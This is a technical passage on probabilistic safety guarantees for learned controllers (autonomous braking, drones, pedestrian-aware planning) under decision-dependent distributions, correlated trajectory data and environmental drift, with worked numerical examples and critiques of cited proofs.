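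## When the controller changes the distribution it was tested on

The worst-case guarantee for the brake delay holds only if the delay does not change which situations the car meets. The controller can also change them. A car that follows closely enters more emergencies with a short gap, and a car that always yields may encourage pedestrians to step out in front of it. The engineers therefore cannot sample from the deployment distribution Q before choosing θ*.

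### Scenarios the controller can and cannot alter

In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), a scenario is a sampled sequence of disturbances over the planning horizon, such as gusts acting on a drone. Engineers can replay the same gusts against every candidate controller because the controller doesn't affect the wind. The drone's path does depend on the controller, so the computer recalculates it for each θ when it evaluates f(θ, δ). The scenario theorem covers such external scenarios without correction.

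Other scenarios are induced, meaning that whoever was driving helped produce them. Logged vehicle states and the reactions of other road users are induced, and the initial gap in the braking example is partly induced. Suppose the controller fails in 1% of episodes that begin with a long gap and 15% of those that begin with a short gap. If human drivers recorded the sample and 10% of their episodes began with a short gap, the controller fails in 2.4% of the sampled episodes. If the controller follows more closely than they did and begins 40% of its episodes with a short gap, it fails in 6.6% of them.

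Engineers can sometimes turn an induced scenario into an external one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) models a pedestrian's next position as a function of the pedestrian's current position, the car's position and command, and a random term for the pedestrian's intentions. The car cannot change the random term, so if the engineers knew the function, they could sample intentions, compute the reaction to each candidate controller, and keep the usual guarantee. The program would usually no longer be convex, so they would need Garatti and Campi's more general theory. Any mistake in the function would also add outcome error, as it does in a simulator.

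Driving benchmarks show how much other vehicles' reactions matter. nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, scores a driving program from 0 to 100. According to *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025), the other vehicles either repeat their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, or follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule, and react. *CaRL* (2025) and *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) report scores in both modes on the same test set.

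| What drives the tested car | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 93.5 | 80.3 | *CaRL* |
| Diffusion Planner, trained on human driving | 90 | 83 | *CaRL* |
| Plan-R1 after imitation training | 85.5 | 81.0 | *When the Score Becomes the Target* |
| Plan-R1 after reinforcement learning | 88.9 | 87.7 | *When the Score Becomes the Target* |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 92.8 | 92.1 | *When the Score Becomes the Target* |

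The human path's collision score falls from 98.8 to 85.6 although the driving is identical, because the recording cannot respond when simulated vehicles behave differently from the ones the human saw. On a harder test set, *Plan-R1* (2025) reports a drop from 86.0 to 68.8. Part of the loss therefore comes from the reaction rule, which can produce unnatural behaviour.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule with agents that learned to react from driving data. In eight-second drives, the same planner collided with other vehicles in 2.33% of cases under the rule, 1.45% with the learned agents and 1.53% with replayed traffic. The learned agents also matched the recorded times to collision more closely. But the recordings show how people reacted to human drivers, so a close match does not prove that the agents would react correctly to an unfamiliar controller.

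### How small errors compound

Induced distributions came up early in imitation learning, which trains a controller to copy an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) observed that a learned controller influences the states on which it is later tested, and showed that the bound on its extra cost then grows with the square of the task's length.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition for how mistakes compound. Suppose the controller makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of an H-step task and never recovers. It makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and then loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. With ε = 0.001, it loses 4.9 steps on average in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200. If it lost only one step per mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. The general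 bound on the expected loss is of order min{H, εH²}.

A scenario guarantee over logged states has the same weakness. Suppose each scenario is the state at one random moment of a separate human drive, and the controller is required to choose the same braking level as the human. Until its first disagreement, the controller visits the same states the human would. The chance of any disagreement in a 30-step episode is therefore at most 30 times the violation probability. To keep that chance below 5%, the engineers must certify a violation probability of at most 1/600, which takes 22,579 scenarios. Even then, the guarantee covers only the states before the first disagreement. The braking example avoids this problem because each scenario is a whole episode in which θ controls the brakes.

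Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, collected training data from the controller's own behaviour instead. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) describes the loop. Each round measures the current controller's loss on the states it reaches, with an expert supplying the correct action. If the controllers do well on average over the rounds, one picked at random performs nearly as well as the expert. The 2020 work on fundamental limits found that, in the worst case, access to such an expert gives no improvement over plain copying.

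### The best controller for the traffic it causes

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, combine such a loop with scenario programs. "Performative" means that a decision changes the data used to judge it. Let P_θ be the distribution of situations when controller θ is on the road, and let V_θ(η) be the violation probability of controller η under P_θ. A performative solution is a controller θ* that minimizes the cost c(η) among all controllers with

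V_θ*(η) ≤ ε.

The solution is self-consistent, because θ* is the safe controller with the lowest objective value for the situations that θ* itself causes. Zhu and Han also describe it as a Nash equilibrium, in which road users and the controller respond optimally to each other.

For example, suppose the controller sets only the following distance, h metres. Longer gaps tempt more drivers to cut in, which increases the gap the car needs. Let φ(h) = 10 + 0.5h be the shortest distance that keeps failures at 5% in the traffic that results when the car follows at h metres. The self-consistent distance is 20 metres, because φ(20) = 20.

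Zhu and Han use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a solution exists. They assume that the set of possible controllers is closed, bounded and convex, that for each P_θ at least one controller is safe, and that P_θ changes continuously with θ. They also assume that no controller has a positive probability of landing exactly on the safety limit.

Kakutani's theorem also requires the set of best responses to each θ to be convex, and Zhu and Han's proof does not establish this. A chance constraint can allow two separate regions of safe controllers, each containing an optimum with the same objective value. The best response may then jump from one region to the other, so that no θ is a best response to itself. Assuming that the best response is unique and varies continuously with θ closes the gap, and Zhu and Han do assume uniqueness when they analyze convergence.

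Their method alternates between deployment and design. The engineers deploy θ_t, draw N_t scenarios from P_θt, solve the scenario program to get θ_{t+1}, and repeat. With exact best responses, the loop converges if φ is a contraction, meaning that some constant K < 1 satisfies

‖φ(θ) − φ(θ′)‖ ≤ K‖θ − θ′‖.

In the following-distance example, K is 0.5. Starting from 12 metres, the loop gives 16, 18, 19 and 19.5. If φ(h) were 10 + 1.2h, a start at 20 metres would give 34, 50.8 and 71, and no distance would be long enough. Zhu and Han show that K falls when the decision influences the distribution less, the cost function is more strongly curved, or the safety constraint leaves more slack.

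The derivation of K has a gap. It first shows that moving the deployed controller by a distance s changes the optimal cost by at most a multiple of s. Strong convexity then bounds the squared distance between the two optimal controllers by a multiple of s, so the distance itself is bounded only by a multiple of √s. For small s, √s is much larger than s, so the derivation does not establish a contraction. The contraction condition is best treated as a separate assumption.

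According to Zhu and Han, the sample size N_t in round t only has to grow like d + ln t, where d is the number of decision variables. The logarithm appears because the chance of an unrepresentative sample falls exponentially with N_t. If the engineers set the confidence parameter for round t to 10⁻⁶/(t(t + 1)), the parameters add up to 10⁻⁶ over infinitely many rounds. The simple formula then requires 781 scenarios in round 1, 941 in round 10 and 1,122 in round 100.

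Zhu and Han illustrate the loop with a linear filter that screens prompts to a language model. In their simulation, the filter and the attackers' prompts settle into a stable state. However, their response formula moves the attackers' prompts in the direction that makes them easier to classify, so the example does not test the loop against evasion.

### What each round certifies

Each round applies the theorem to scenarios from P_θt, so it certifies that V_θt(θ_{t+1}) ≤ ε, but the car will meet situations from P_θ_{t+1}. In the following-distance example, a car that moves from 12 to 16 metres is safe enough for the traffic that 12 metres caused, but the traffic at 16 metres requires 18. Every round of that sequence deploys a car that fails more than 5% of the time. Starting from 40 metres gives 30, 25 and 22.5, each longer than its own traffic requires.

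Zhu and Han's Assumption 5 supplies a correction, although they do not use it for this purpose. It states that for some constant L and every fixed controller η,

|V_θ(η) − V_θ′(η)| ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖.

Setting η = θ_{t+1} and comparing the two deployed controllers gives

V_θ_{t+1}(θ_{t+1}) ≤ V_θt(θ_{t+1}) + L‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖ ≤ ε + L‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖.

With ε = 0.05, L = 0.4 and a step of 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.09. Errors from earlier rounds do not accumulate, because each round draws fresh scenarios. The confidence is still 1 − β, because L is an assumption and adds no randomness.

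To keep the failure rate at 5% with a step of 0.1, the engineers must certify at 0.01, which takes 3,764 scenarios. They can also limit the step by adding ‖η − θ_t‖ ≤ r to the program. This constraint is convex and involves no scenario, so there are still at most five support constraints. If no controller within distance r of the current one is safe in every sampled scenario, they keep the current one, whose own certificate still holds.

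| Certified level | Scenarios per round | Largest step | Rounds to move a distance of 1 | Total scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 941 | 0.025 | 40 | 37,640 |
| 0.025 | 1,506 | 0.0625 | 16 | 24,096 |
| 0.01 | 3,764 | 0.1 | 10 | 37,640 |

The total is smallest when half of the 5% goes to sampling and half to the step. A single step of 0.125 or more uses up the whole tolerance, however many scenarios the engineers draw.

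*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar correction to keep every round safe. The method adjusts a single threshold, starting from a value where the loss is zero. Each round lowers the threshold as far as possible while keeping the sum of the measured loss, a margin for sampling error, and a constant times the step size below the target. With high probability, every deployed threshold then meets the target, and the loss at the last one is close to it.

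Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated loan system in which applicants could lower their predicted risk score by 0.3 if doing so would get them automatic approval. They estimated that the sensitivity of the loss was at most 1.38. The final risk stayed below the target of 0.3 whenever the constant was at least as large as the sensitivity, and also for some smaller values, such as 0.5. The sensitivity is usually unknown in real applications, and they suggest using knowledge of the problem to judge its likely range. Braking engineers would have to do the same for L, since measuring it directly means putting different controllers on the road.

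### Where the convergence claim breaks down

Zhu and Han claim that the loop with sampled scenarios converges almost surely to the unique performative solution. Their proof assumes (Assumption 7) that as N grows with ε fixed, the solution of the scenario program gets arbitrarily close to the optimal controller among those with a violation probability of at most ε.

A scenario program that keeps all its scenarios requires safety in every one of them, so with more scenarios it approaches the robust solution, which is the controller with the lowest objective value among those that are safe in every situation. *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (2019) reviews a 2018 proof of this for convex programs and shows that convergence can fail when the set of decisions is not compact. *Ergodic Approach to Robust Optimization and Infinite Programming Problems*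 (Pérez-Aros, 2019) proves a version for nonconvex programs.

A one-parameter example shows the difference. Suppose δ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the goal is to find the smallest θ that is at least δ. At ε = 0.05 the chance-constrained optimum is 0.95. The scenario solution is the largest sampled δ, which averages 0.95 with 19 scenarios and 0.9987 with 753. As scenarios are added, it approaches 1, so the error tends to 0.05 instead of zero. Zhu and Han justify the assumption by combining the scenario theorem with the stability of strongly convex problems. But the theorem bounds the violation probability only from above, so a controller that fails 0.1% of the time and one that fails 5% of the time both satisfy it.

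Assumption 7 can therefore hold only if the chance-constrained and robust solutions coincide. Zhu and Han's condition for existence nearly rules this out, because it requires that situations land exactly on the safety limit with probability zero. The robust controller then has some slack in almost every situation, so engineers can move it slightly towards a controller with a lower objective value while raising its violation probability only a little above zero. The chance-constrained optimum is therefore strictly lower, unless the safety requirement has no effect on the optimal value. Without Zhu and Han's condition, the two solutions can coincide. If 10% of episodes are the same worst case, for example, a controller that fails at most 5% of the time must handle it.

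One fix is to discard some of the hardest scenarios. In the one-parameter example, the engineers can drop the 12 largest of 753 values and still certify a violation probability of at most 5% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. The average violation probability is then 1.7%. With 100,000 scenarios, they can drop about 4.7%, and the solution does approach 0.95. With several parameters, choosing which scenarios to drop is a hard computational problem, and the guarantee requires a looser bound.

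Another fix is to accept the robust solution as the target. The contraction condition must then hold for the robust best response. A small L does not ensure this, because a new situation with a probability of one in a billion can move the robust solution a long way while barely changing any failure rate.

Logarithmic growth is also slightly too slow. In the one-parameter example, suppose the engineers use N_t = 40(ln t + c) scenarios for some constant c, as the simple formula suggests. The chance that the solution of round t has a violation probability above v then falls like t^(40 ln(1 − v)). For v below about 2.5%, these chances add up to infinity, so the solution falls short of 1 by more than 2.4% in infinitely many rounds. A schedule that grows like (ln t)² avoids this.

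The safety bound ε + L‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖ holds whether or not θ_t converges. But if θ_t keeps changing, the correction term L‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖ never disappears, and the engineers must keep compensating for it with more scenarios or smaller steps.

### Ambiguity sets that depend on the decision

The step correction amounts to an ambiguity set around P_θt whose radius grows with the distance from θ_t. If the engineers consider only controllers within 0.1 of θ_t and L is 0.4, a fixed set covers every reaction, and one round at a level of 0.01 is enough. Heinlein and colleagues' result applies here.

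In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) let the whole ambiguity set change with the decision. They assume a reference distribution for each decision, from data or expert judgement, and build the set around it. Each step of their algorithm takes the set for the previous decision and finds the decision with the lowest worst-case average loss over it. The algorithm converges to a stable decision, which is the best response to its own ambiguity set. The stable decision can be worse than the optimal one, which takes into account how each alternative would change the set, and they bound the difference.

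The set's centre describes how people are expected to react, and its radius describes how uncertain the engineers are about that reaction. Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues (2026) let the radius depend on the decision in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*, which covers a class of problems that includes choosing a portfolio. For the braking controller, a larger radius would suit settings far from any the engineers have tried on the road. Both works optimize average losses, so neither directly bounds a violation probability.

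### Planning around people who react

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues apply a step correction to planning, but they measure the change in distance instead of probability. Their planner predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps the car clear of a tube of radius r around it. The pedestrian should stay inside the tube in at least 90% of runs. In each episode the planner runs the current plan many times and finds the radius q that the observed paths require. The next radius must be at least

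q + b × (change in the plan),

where b bounds how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the plan. The next plan also depends on the next radius, so the planner has to solve for both together. A simpler formula uses κ, a bound on how much a change in the radius can shift the pedestrian's path through its effect on the plan. If q is smaller than the current radius r, the next radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

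In a simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per episode, the corrected radius settled at about 0.78 and the tube kept its 90% coverage. When the planner recalibrated without the correction, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius stopped changing. A fixed radius of 0.54, calibrated once, also had almost no coverage. The coverage figures measure how often the pedestrian stayed in the tube, and leaving it does not necessarily mean a collision.

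The second experiment flew one quadcopter among five others. The radius started at 8 metres, and with q = 1.31 and κ = 0.6 the formula gives 3.82 metres for the next episode. By episode 5 the radius was down to 1.02 metres, and the reward for progress towards the goal eventually rose from 1.6 to 2.68. No method had a collision in the test runs, with or without the correction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions and changed their behaviour little, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether the correction is needed. Their convergence proof requires κ below 1/3. At κ = 0.6 the proof's error bound triples in every round, yet the radius still settled, which shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

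A correction in distance leaves the risk level unchanged, so the engineers can widen the safety margin and keep certifying at 5%. But it assumes that a small change in the car's plan moves each pedestrian only slightly. Braking a little earlier can make a pedestrian at the kerb cross instead of wait, which changes the pedestrian's path by several metres. The bound b would then have to be very large. The probability that a pedestrian crosses may still change gradually. If a step of 0.1 makes 4% of pedestrians cross who would otherwise have waited, the correction in probability adds at most 4 percentage points, even if every one of those crossings ends in a failure.

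## Correlated scenarios taken from trajectories

Even when nobody on the road reacts to the controller, the way engineers collect scenarios can invalidate the guarantee. They often record scenarios while driving. A car that logs ten steps per second records 753 situations in about 75 seconds, and it may follow the same truck along the same wet road the whole time. The scenario theorem requires independent draws, but these steps are not even exchangeable, because neighbouring steps resemble each other more than distant ones do.

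Consider a simple model in which the situation depends only on the vehicle ahead and changes only when another vehicle takes its place. This happens with probability 4.9% at each step, and each new situation is drawn independently from P. Every step then has distribution P, but 753 steps contain only about 38 different situations on average. The binomial sum at ε = 0.05 is 0.96 for 38 independent scenarios, compared with 2 × 10⁻¹² for 753. Engineers who enter N = 753 would therefore claim near certainty when the data support very little confidence.

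The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the correlated sample, and it depends on the question. If engineers want to estimate how often a fixed controller fails, and the correlation between two steps is multiplied by r for each step separating them, N steps are about as informative as N(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. In the example r is 0.951, so the 753 steps are about as informative as 19 independent ones. That is fewer than 38 because a vehicle that stays ahead for a long time counts many times in the average.

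### Whole runs as scenarios

Engineers can avoid the problem by treating a whole run as one scenario, as the braking example does. The theorem depends only on whether θ is safe in each scenario. Since f(θ, δ) is the required margin minus the smallest gap in the run, it equals the largest shortfall at any step. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so the program still has at most five support constraints, each a whole run. The steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, even one the engineers don't know.

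The guarantee also becomes more useful because it limits the chance of any violation during a run. A violation probability of 5% per step allows an average of 1.5 bad steps in a 30-step run, so every run could contain a violation.

The drawback is that N counts runs. At 30 steps each, 753 runs contain 22,590 steps but count as only 753 scenarios, and logging at a higher rate adds none. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025), for example, treats each continuous trajectory as one sample, even though the computer stores many points along it. Longer runs also give the controller more chances to fail, so a bound for three-second episodes does not apply to hour-long drives.

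*SPoRt* (2025) applies the same idea to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. If all sampled trajectories are safe, its theorem gives the same bound as direct trials of a finished controller, so the braking engineers would again need 270 safe runs.

More complicated designs need many more runs. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) uses sampled trajectories to construct a barrier certificate, a function of the system's state that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. In one experiment where some sampled trajectories were unsafe, the certified risk was 0.387, although the measured risk was only 0.013, and the computation took about nine hours. More trajectories would have tightened the bound but lengthened the computation. According to *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (Lavaei, 2025), the scenario approach may need millions of separate trajectories in practice, which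 makes it suitable mainly for simulators.

The runs' starting conditions must also be independent. Runs stay correlated if each begins where the last one ended, or if engineers draw new traffic for each run but keep the same weather. Runs from one day share its weather, just as runs of one car share its hidden fault.

### Keeping one step in every k

Sometimes engineers have only one long run, for example because nobody can restart a power grid to collect data. They can then keep a few steps that are far enough apart to be almost independent. Working out how large the gap must be requires two definitions, given here as in *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method with Dependent Data* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2024).

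A sequence of situations is stationary if a stretch of any given length has the same joint distribution wherever it begins. The β-mixing coefficient, written b(k) here to keep it apart from the confidence parameter β, measures how much the past still reveals about the future after a gap of k steps:

b(k) = sup_n E[ sup_A |Pr(A | steps up to n) − Pr(A)| ],

where A ranges over all events that depend only on step n + k and later ones. The inner part is the total variation distance between the future as predicted from one particular past and the future as predicted from nothing. The expectation averages this distance over possible pasts. The sequence is β-mixing if b(k) tends to zero as k grows. In the example with the vehicle ahead, b(k) = e^(−k/20), which is the chance that the same vehicle is still there k steps later.

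Suppose that the engineers keep m steps, each k steps after the last. Given the first m − 1 of them, the distribution of the final one is on average within b(k) of P. Replacing it with an independent draw from P therefore changes the probability of any event by at most b(k). The same argument applies to the kept step before it, and so on back to the second. After m − 1 replacements all m situations are independent, and the total change is at most (m − 1)·b(k). One such event is that the controller designed from these m steps has a violation probability above ε. Hence

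Pr{V(θ*) > ε} ≤ (binomial sum for m scenarios) + (m − 1)·b(k).

With b(k) = e^(−k/20) and m = 753, the added term falls to 10⁻⁶ when k ≥ 20 ln(752 × 10⁶) = 408.8. The engineers must keep one step in every 409 and record about 308,000 steps in all. The binomial sum is so small at N = 753 that the total is still about 10⁻⁶. Slower mixing raises the cost in proportion:

| Mixing coefficient | Spacing | Steps recorded | Driving time at ten steps per second |
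|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−k/20) | 409 | 308,000 | 8.5 hours |
| e^(−k/200) | 4,088 | 3.07 million | 85 hours |
| e^(−k/2000) | 40,877 | 30.7 million | 854 hours |

The exact binomial sum requires fewer than 753 scenarios, so the engineers can use a shorter recording by splitting the 10⁻⁶ equally between the two terms. They then need 475 scenarios spaced 414 steps apart, or about 196,000 steps in total. If each scenario is a 30-step episode cut from the recording, the gap is measured from the end of one episode to the start of the next, so 753 episodes must start 438 steps apart.

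Blocking is a related technique that keeps more of the data. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) traces it to work by Yu in 1994. The analyst cuts the sequence into 2m blocks of equal length and uses every other one, leaving the skipped blocks as gaps. The m remaining blocks are nearly independent, and m replaces the number of steps as the sample size. Liu and colleagues use blocks of length a to bound the average loss of a predictor that looks back l steps. Their confidence parameter must exceed 2m·b(a − l), so a short recording cannot support high confidence. The original 75-second recording has the same problem, because thinning it at an added failure probability of 10⁻⁶ leaves only three of its 753 steps.

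Thinning is wasteful because it must work for every process with the same b(k). In the example, about 15,400 steps, one-twentieth of what thinning requires, contain 753 different situations on average. If the log shows when the vehicle ahead changes, the engineers can take one scenario per vehicle and need no mixing coefficient.

### A claim that dependence costs nothing

The thinned guarantee covers only the controller computed from the thinned steps, not one designed on all 308,000 steps. A uniform bound covers every controller in a class at once, so it holds for any controller in the class that is safe on the sample, however the engineers found it. The bound depends on the size of the class, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible pattern of safe and unsafe outcomes.

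Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, a preprint, claims that the standard uniform bounds hold for dependent data in exactly the same form as for independent data. For scenario programs he assumes a stationary sequence, a finite VC dimension D, and a program that always has a solution. With probability at least 1 − β, a controller that is safe in all N scenarios then has a violation probability of at most

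(4/N)·(D ln(2eN/D) + ln(4/β)).

The bound contains no mixing coefficient and shrinks like (ln N)/N. A sufficient sample size is N = (5/ε)·(D ln(40/ε) + ln(4/β)), the same as Alamo and colleagues obtained for independent scenarios in 2009. If every scenario adds one linear constraint on the five braking parameters, D is at most 5 and N is 4,863. That is more than six times the 753 given by the simple formula, which comes from the sharper convex theorem. That theorem relies on independence, and Lauer says his method does not extend it to correlated scenarios. When the VC dimension is infinite, he uses a safety margin instead, and N grows like 1/ε².

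The theorem is false as stated, so it does not justify using every step of a drive without checking how fast the drive mixes. For a counterexample, consider the earlier one-parameter controller, whose braking margin just suffices for the hardest sampled situation. Suppose difficulty is uniform between 0 and 1, and each sample consists of one randomly drawn situation repeated forever. The sequence is stationary and D is 1, so according to the formula, 2,189 scenarios are enough for the violation probability to exceed 5% in at most one sample in a million. But the controller handles only situations no harder than the one drawn, so its violation probability exceeds 5% in 95% of samples.

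The theorem also fails for a well-behaved sequence. Suppose the vehicle ahead changes with probability 4.9% per step, so that b(k) = e^(−k/20). With 2,189 steps, the chance that the violation probability exceeds 5% is about 0.45%, some 4,500 times the theorem's bound.

The error is in a step that works for independent data. Lauer pairs each scenario with an independent copy and then randomly swaps scenarios with their copies, assuming that this leaves the joint distribution unchanged. But if two scenarios are equal because they come from the same stretch of road, swapping only one of them for its copy means they are no longer equal. The margin version relies on a concentration inequality with the same error. If the result of one fair coin toss is copied 753 times, the average is 1 with probability one half, but under the inequality the probability of an average above 0.9 is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

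Correct versions of the argument account for dependence. Truong, in *Generalization Error Bounds on Deep Learning with Markov Datasets*, carries out the corresponding step for Markov chains, in which the next state depends on the past only through the present one. The resulting bound has an extra term that grows as the chain's spectral gap shrinks. The spectral gap measures how quickly the influence of past states fades. For functions bounded by 1 and the 2,189 steps above, the extra term is about 0.15, or three times the tolerated 5%. *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data*, an annotated reading list, includes a result that classes of finite VC dimension satisfy uniform laws of averages under strong dependence. This result guarantees eventual convergence but doesn't bound the number of steps needed.

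Engineers can still get a uniform guarantee by thinning the recorded steps and then applying the bound for independent scenarios. Keeping 4,863 steps at a spacing of 447 requires recording about 2.2 million steps. Any controller that is safe at every recorded step is also safe at the kept ones, so the guarantee covers it, with a total confidence parameter of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

### Average losses and fixed dynamics

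Dependence is less harmful when the aim is a low average loss. Sample average approximation chooses the decision with the lowest average loss over the sample. *Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Optimization with Dependent Data* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the solutions from this method converge to the best decision when the data come from a single run. The result assumes φ-mixing, whose coefficients use the worst past instead of the average over pasts in b(k), and requires these coefficients to have a finite sum. The paper's finite-sample bound shrinks faster than is possible even with independent data, so only the convergence result is usable.

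They also discuss restarting the process many times and keeping only the last state of each run. This produces independent samples but discards almost all the states, and if a run is too short, its final state is biased towards its starting point. The number of steps needed is similar to that for thinning, since both methods need enough steps per sample for the influence of the earlier state to fade. Engineers can avoid this wait if they can draw the starting states directly from the deployment distribution.

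For constraints on averages, *Stochastic-Constrained Stochastic Optimization with Markovian Data* (2023) bounds the excess objective value and the constraint violation in terms of the chain's mixing time. According to *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, matching the error of independent data usually requires multiplying the number of observations by the mixing time. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) avoids this multiplication for the squared prediction error once the sample is large enough. The braking engineers need a bound on the violation probability with a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁶, which none of these results provides.

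A single run can also reveal a system's fixed laws, even though it gives little information about how often situations occur. If brake force depends on speed and command in a fixed way, correlated measurements can determine the relationship as long as the commands vary enough, a condition control theorists call persistent excitation. Lavaei uses this condition to design safe controllers from repeated recordings of systems with random noise, where the steps in a recording may depend on each other. He searches for a barrier certificate whose expected value can rise only slightly from one step to the next, which limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state. In one of his three simulated examples, no safe controller existed when he treated the noise as a worst-case disturbance, but the probabilistic method found one.

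In return, he needs assumptions that scenario programs don't require. The dynamics must be polynomial, and the engineers must know a list of terms that includes all the relevant ones, as well as upper bounds on the mean and covariance of the noise. They can estimate these bounds by repeating the same commands from the same starting state.

### What a single run cannot show

The spacing of 409 steps relies on the assumed mixing rate. If b(k) is really e^(−k/40), the added failure probability at that spacing is 2.7% instead of 10⁻⁶. If b(k) is e^(−k/200), the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

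Theory can supply the form of b(k). For example, *Confidence intervals for nonparametric regression* (2022) notes that b(k) falls exponentially for a stationary Markov chain that is geometrically ergodic, meaning that the chain approaches its long-run distribution at a geometric rate. The rate must come from a model of the system or from data. Data are a poor source because the engineers need b(409) to be about 10⁻⁹, which no recording of realistic length can measure. They can at best estimate b(k) at short gaps and extrapolate. Even the short-gap estimates are difficult, because b(k) is a total variation distance between distributions of long sequences, and earlier examples showed that samples can fail to distinguish a distance of 0.5 from zero.

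*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) gives a method, called sectioning, for building confidence intervals from dependent data without estimating the rate. It compares estimates from separate stretches of the sequence. Its coverage is exact only as the sequence length goes to infinity, so it does not help with a failure probability of one in a million.

The coefficient can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose a system halves its state at each step and then adds either 0 or ½ by coin toss. After 20 steps, the starting state affects the current one by less than a millionth. But the current state's binary digits still contain those of the starting state, so b(k) equals 1 for every k and thinning never works. *Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) replaces mixing with a contraction assumption, under which two copies of a system that receive the same random inputs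 move closer together. It derives learning rates for such chains, though again for average losses.

Long-lived regimes are a greater danger for the braking controller. Suppose that dry spells last 28 hours on average and rain lasts 7, so that roads are wet 20% of the time. A continuous recording of 8.5 hours has a 59% chance of containing no rain. A controller designed from such a recording may fail on every wet road, and nothing in the recording would reveal this. Traffic within the dry spell may well mix at the rate e^(−k/20), which is the rate engineers would estimate. But the true b(k) includes the weather and falls like 0.32·e^(−k/200,000), even if the steps are otherwise independent. Keeping 753 steps after thinning would then require about nine years of driving.

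Spreading the same hours over separate days works much better than extending one drive. If the engineers make 30 drives of 17 minutes each, weeks apart, the chance that all of them are dry is about 0.1%. Each drive is then close to a run with a fresh start, so the engineers should use the number of drives as the sample size when they calculate the guarantee.

Stationarity is also an assumption, and thinning neither tests nor repairs it. The engineers may extract 753 almost independent situations from a year of recordings, but all of them come from that year's traffic. If a new speed limit or a different radar later changes the distribution, the bound still applies to the old one, however small b(k) is.

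## Environments that drift after the scenarios are collected

An environment can drift as tyres wear, traffic grows, or a city lowers its speed limits. Suppose the recorded episodes are independent, but episode t comes from its own distribution P_t. The drift rate Δ is the largest total variation distance between the distributions of two successive episodes, so no event's probability changes by more than Δ from one episode to the next. A rainy week in a stationary climate is correlation rather than drift, because the distribution of each episode stays the same.

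A single drift rate Δ suits gradual change, such as wear, but is poorly suited to sudden change. If a new radar shifts the distribution by 0.1 overnight, Δ must be at least 0.1 even if nothing else ever changes. Seasons move the distribution away and later bring it back. In the earlier example, the distributions for roads with 0.2% ice and roads with 20% ice are 0.198 apart. If engineers record 20,000 episodes between midsummer and midwinter, about 110 a day, the drift averages about 10⁻⁵ per episode.

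### What old episodes cost

The engineers design the controller from the last N episodes, and the car then meets the next one. Let V_now(θ) be the violation probability in that next episode. An episode recorded a steps earlier comes from a distribution within aΔ of the current one. Replacing the N episodes one at a time with fresh draws, as in the argument for thinned steps, gives

Pr{V_now(θ*) > ε} ≤ (binomial sum) + ΔN(N + 1)/2.

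With N = 753 and Δ = 10⁻⁶, the added term is 0.28, compared with a nominal β of 10⁻⁶. Keeping the added term below 10⁻⁶ would require a drift rate under 4 × 10⁻¹², which would be very hard to justify in practice.

The bound is so poor because it assumes that the controller is unsafe if even one episode is stale, although one stale episode among 753 does little harm. Total variation distance lets us pair each old episode with a current one so that the two differ with probability at most aΔ, and the 0.28 is the expected number of pairs that differ.

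Average statements avoid this. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, compare the data sequence with the sequence in which the new point and the i-th old point have swapped places. The loss of coverage is at most the average of these total variation distances over i, where the additive bound takes a sum. For independent data, each distance is at most twice the distance between the two points' distributions. The same swap works for scenario programs and gives an average violation probability of at most

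d/(N + 1) + ΔN.

For the braking controller this is 0.66% + 0.08%, or 0.74%.

A high-confidence statement survives too, if the engineers let drift raise the risk level instead of β. Take any five episodes and the controller they determine. Suppose that this controller's current violation probability exceeds ε′ + Δ(N + 6)/2. The other N − 5 episodes are on average at most (N + 6)/2 steps old, so the controller's average violation probability over their distributions was above ε′. It was therefore safe in all of them with probability below (1 − ε′)^(N−5), because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are equal. Five episodes always suffice to determine θ*, and there are C(N, 5) ways to choose them, so

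Pr{V_now(θ*) > ε′ + Δ(N + 6)/2} ≤ C(N, 5)(1 − ε′)^(N−5).

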